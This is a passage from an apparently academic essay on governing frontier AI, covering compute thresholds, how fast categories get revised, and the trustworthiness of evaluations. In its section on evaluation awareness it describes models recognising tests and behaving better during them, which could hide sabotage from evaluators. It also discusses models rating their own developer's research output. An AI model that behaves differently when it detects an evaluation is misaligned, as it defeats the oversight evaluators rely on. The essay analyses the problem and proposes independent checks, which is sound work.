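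*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a governance regime for all AI is unlikely to be possible at present, because the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller organisations that the state can hardly observe, and because people use AI for a vast range of purposes. It therefore recommends trying to govern only the frontier. This makes it more important to know where the frontier is, even though it moves with each new generation of models.

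Jasanoff told Harvard Magazine that people seem to have no time to take stock partly because they have put innovation ahead of the greater good. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its work on Astra supports her view that speed is partly a choice, because it shows developers can slow down. But one company's pause does not slow its competitors, and a regulator has to work at the pace of the whole industry.

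A stronger reply is that names and institutions often outlast the content that people first gave them. Regulators still apply the word "frontier" and the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to models that nobody had built when negotiators in Brussels chose the threshold. Speed mainly affects who can revise a category. Anthropic revised its policy again within two months in 2026, while the Commission's review of the compute threshold had gone on for more than a year without a new figure. As models change faster, a category depends more on whoever can revise it most quickly, which at present is usually the developer.

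Collins and Evans assumed that politics moves faster than scientific agreement. In frontier AI, the models change faster than either. Co-production can still be useful if analysts adapt it to track revisions to a category instead of waiting for the category to settle. They would date each version of the category, identify who had the power to change it, and check which staff, tests and legal duties carried over from the previous one.

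### When the model takes part in the test

Frontier models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. The rats in the CIIT study could not affect its results in this way. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate at which the model recognised evaluations rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary cases, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. The tests will then report a rate of misbehaviour of

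*m*(1 − *r*)

If the true rate is 10 per cent, the measured rate will be 9.8 per cent when the model recognises 2 per cent of the tests, and 7.9 per cent when it recognises 20.6 per cent. An error of that size would rarely change a decision. But the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test, and a scenario designed to tempt a model into sabotage may look more artificial than a routine request. If the model recognised nearly all such scenarios and few other tests, the tests could miss nearly all the sabotage even with a low overall recognition rate.

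Developers and evaluators also use models to help judge the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and said its own models had made the ratings. METR's investigators relied on an OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts of OpenAI's agents.

Anthropic's figure matters because governments worry about AI that can build its successors. The company decided what "leads" means, and its models applied the definition. A rater with a constant bias would distort both months' figures but would probably not create such a steep rise by itself. But if Anthropic had used a newer and more generous model to rate the later work, part of the rise could have come from the change of rater.

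Co-production can easily include the model among the participants, and even Sudall, a critic, remarks that producers need not be people. But including it does not show how much it changed the result. The problem is not entirely new, since Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

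The philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a looping effect explains more of what is new. Hacking observed that people change in response to how others classify them, so the classification may have to change too. Training AI models can create a similar loop. A developer may train its next model on published descriptions of earlier tests, or reward the kind of behaviour that scored well on them, and the old tests then measure something different. This can happen without the model having any wish to deceive.

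Co-production needs to be combined here with methods that can measure the effect, most importantly experimental design. Researchers can make tests more like ordinary use, and compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour elsewhere. They can also have people, or a competitor's model, rate a sample of the same work. If independent raters produced a figure close to Anthropic's 26 per cent, it would matter much less that the original figure came from the company's own models.
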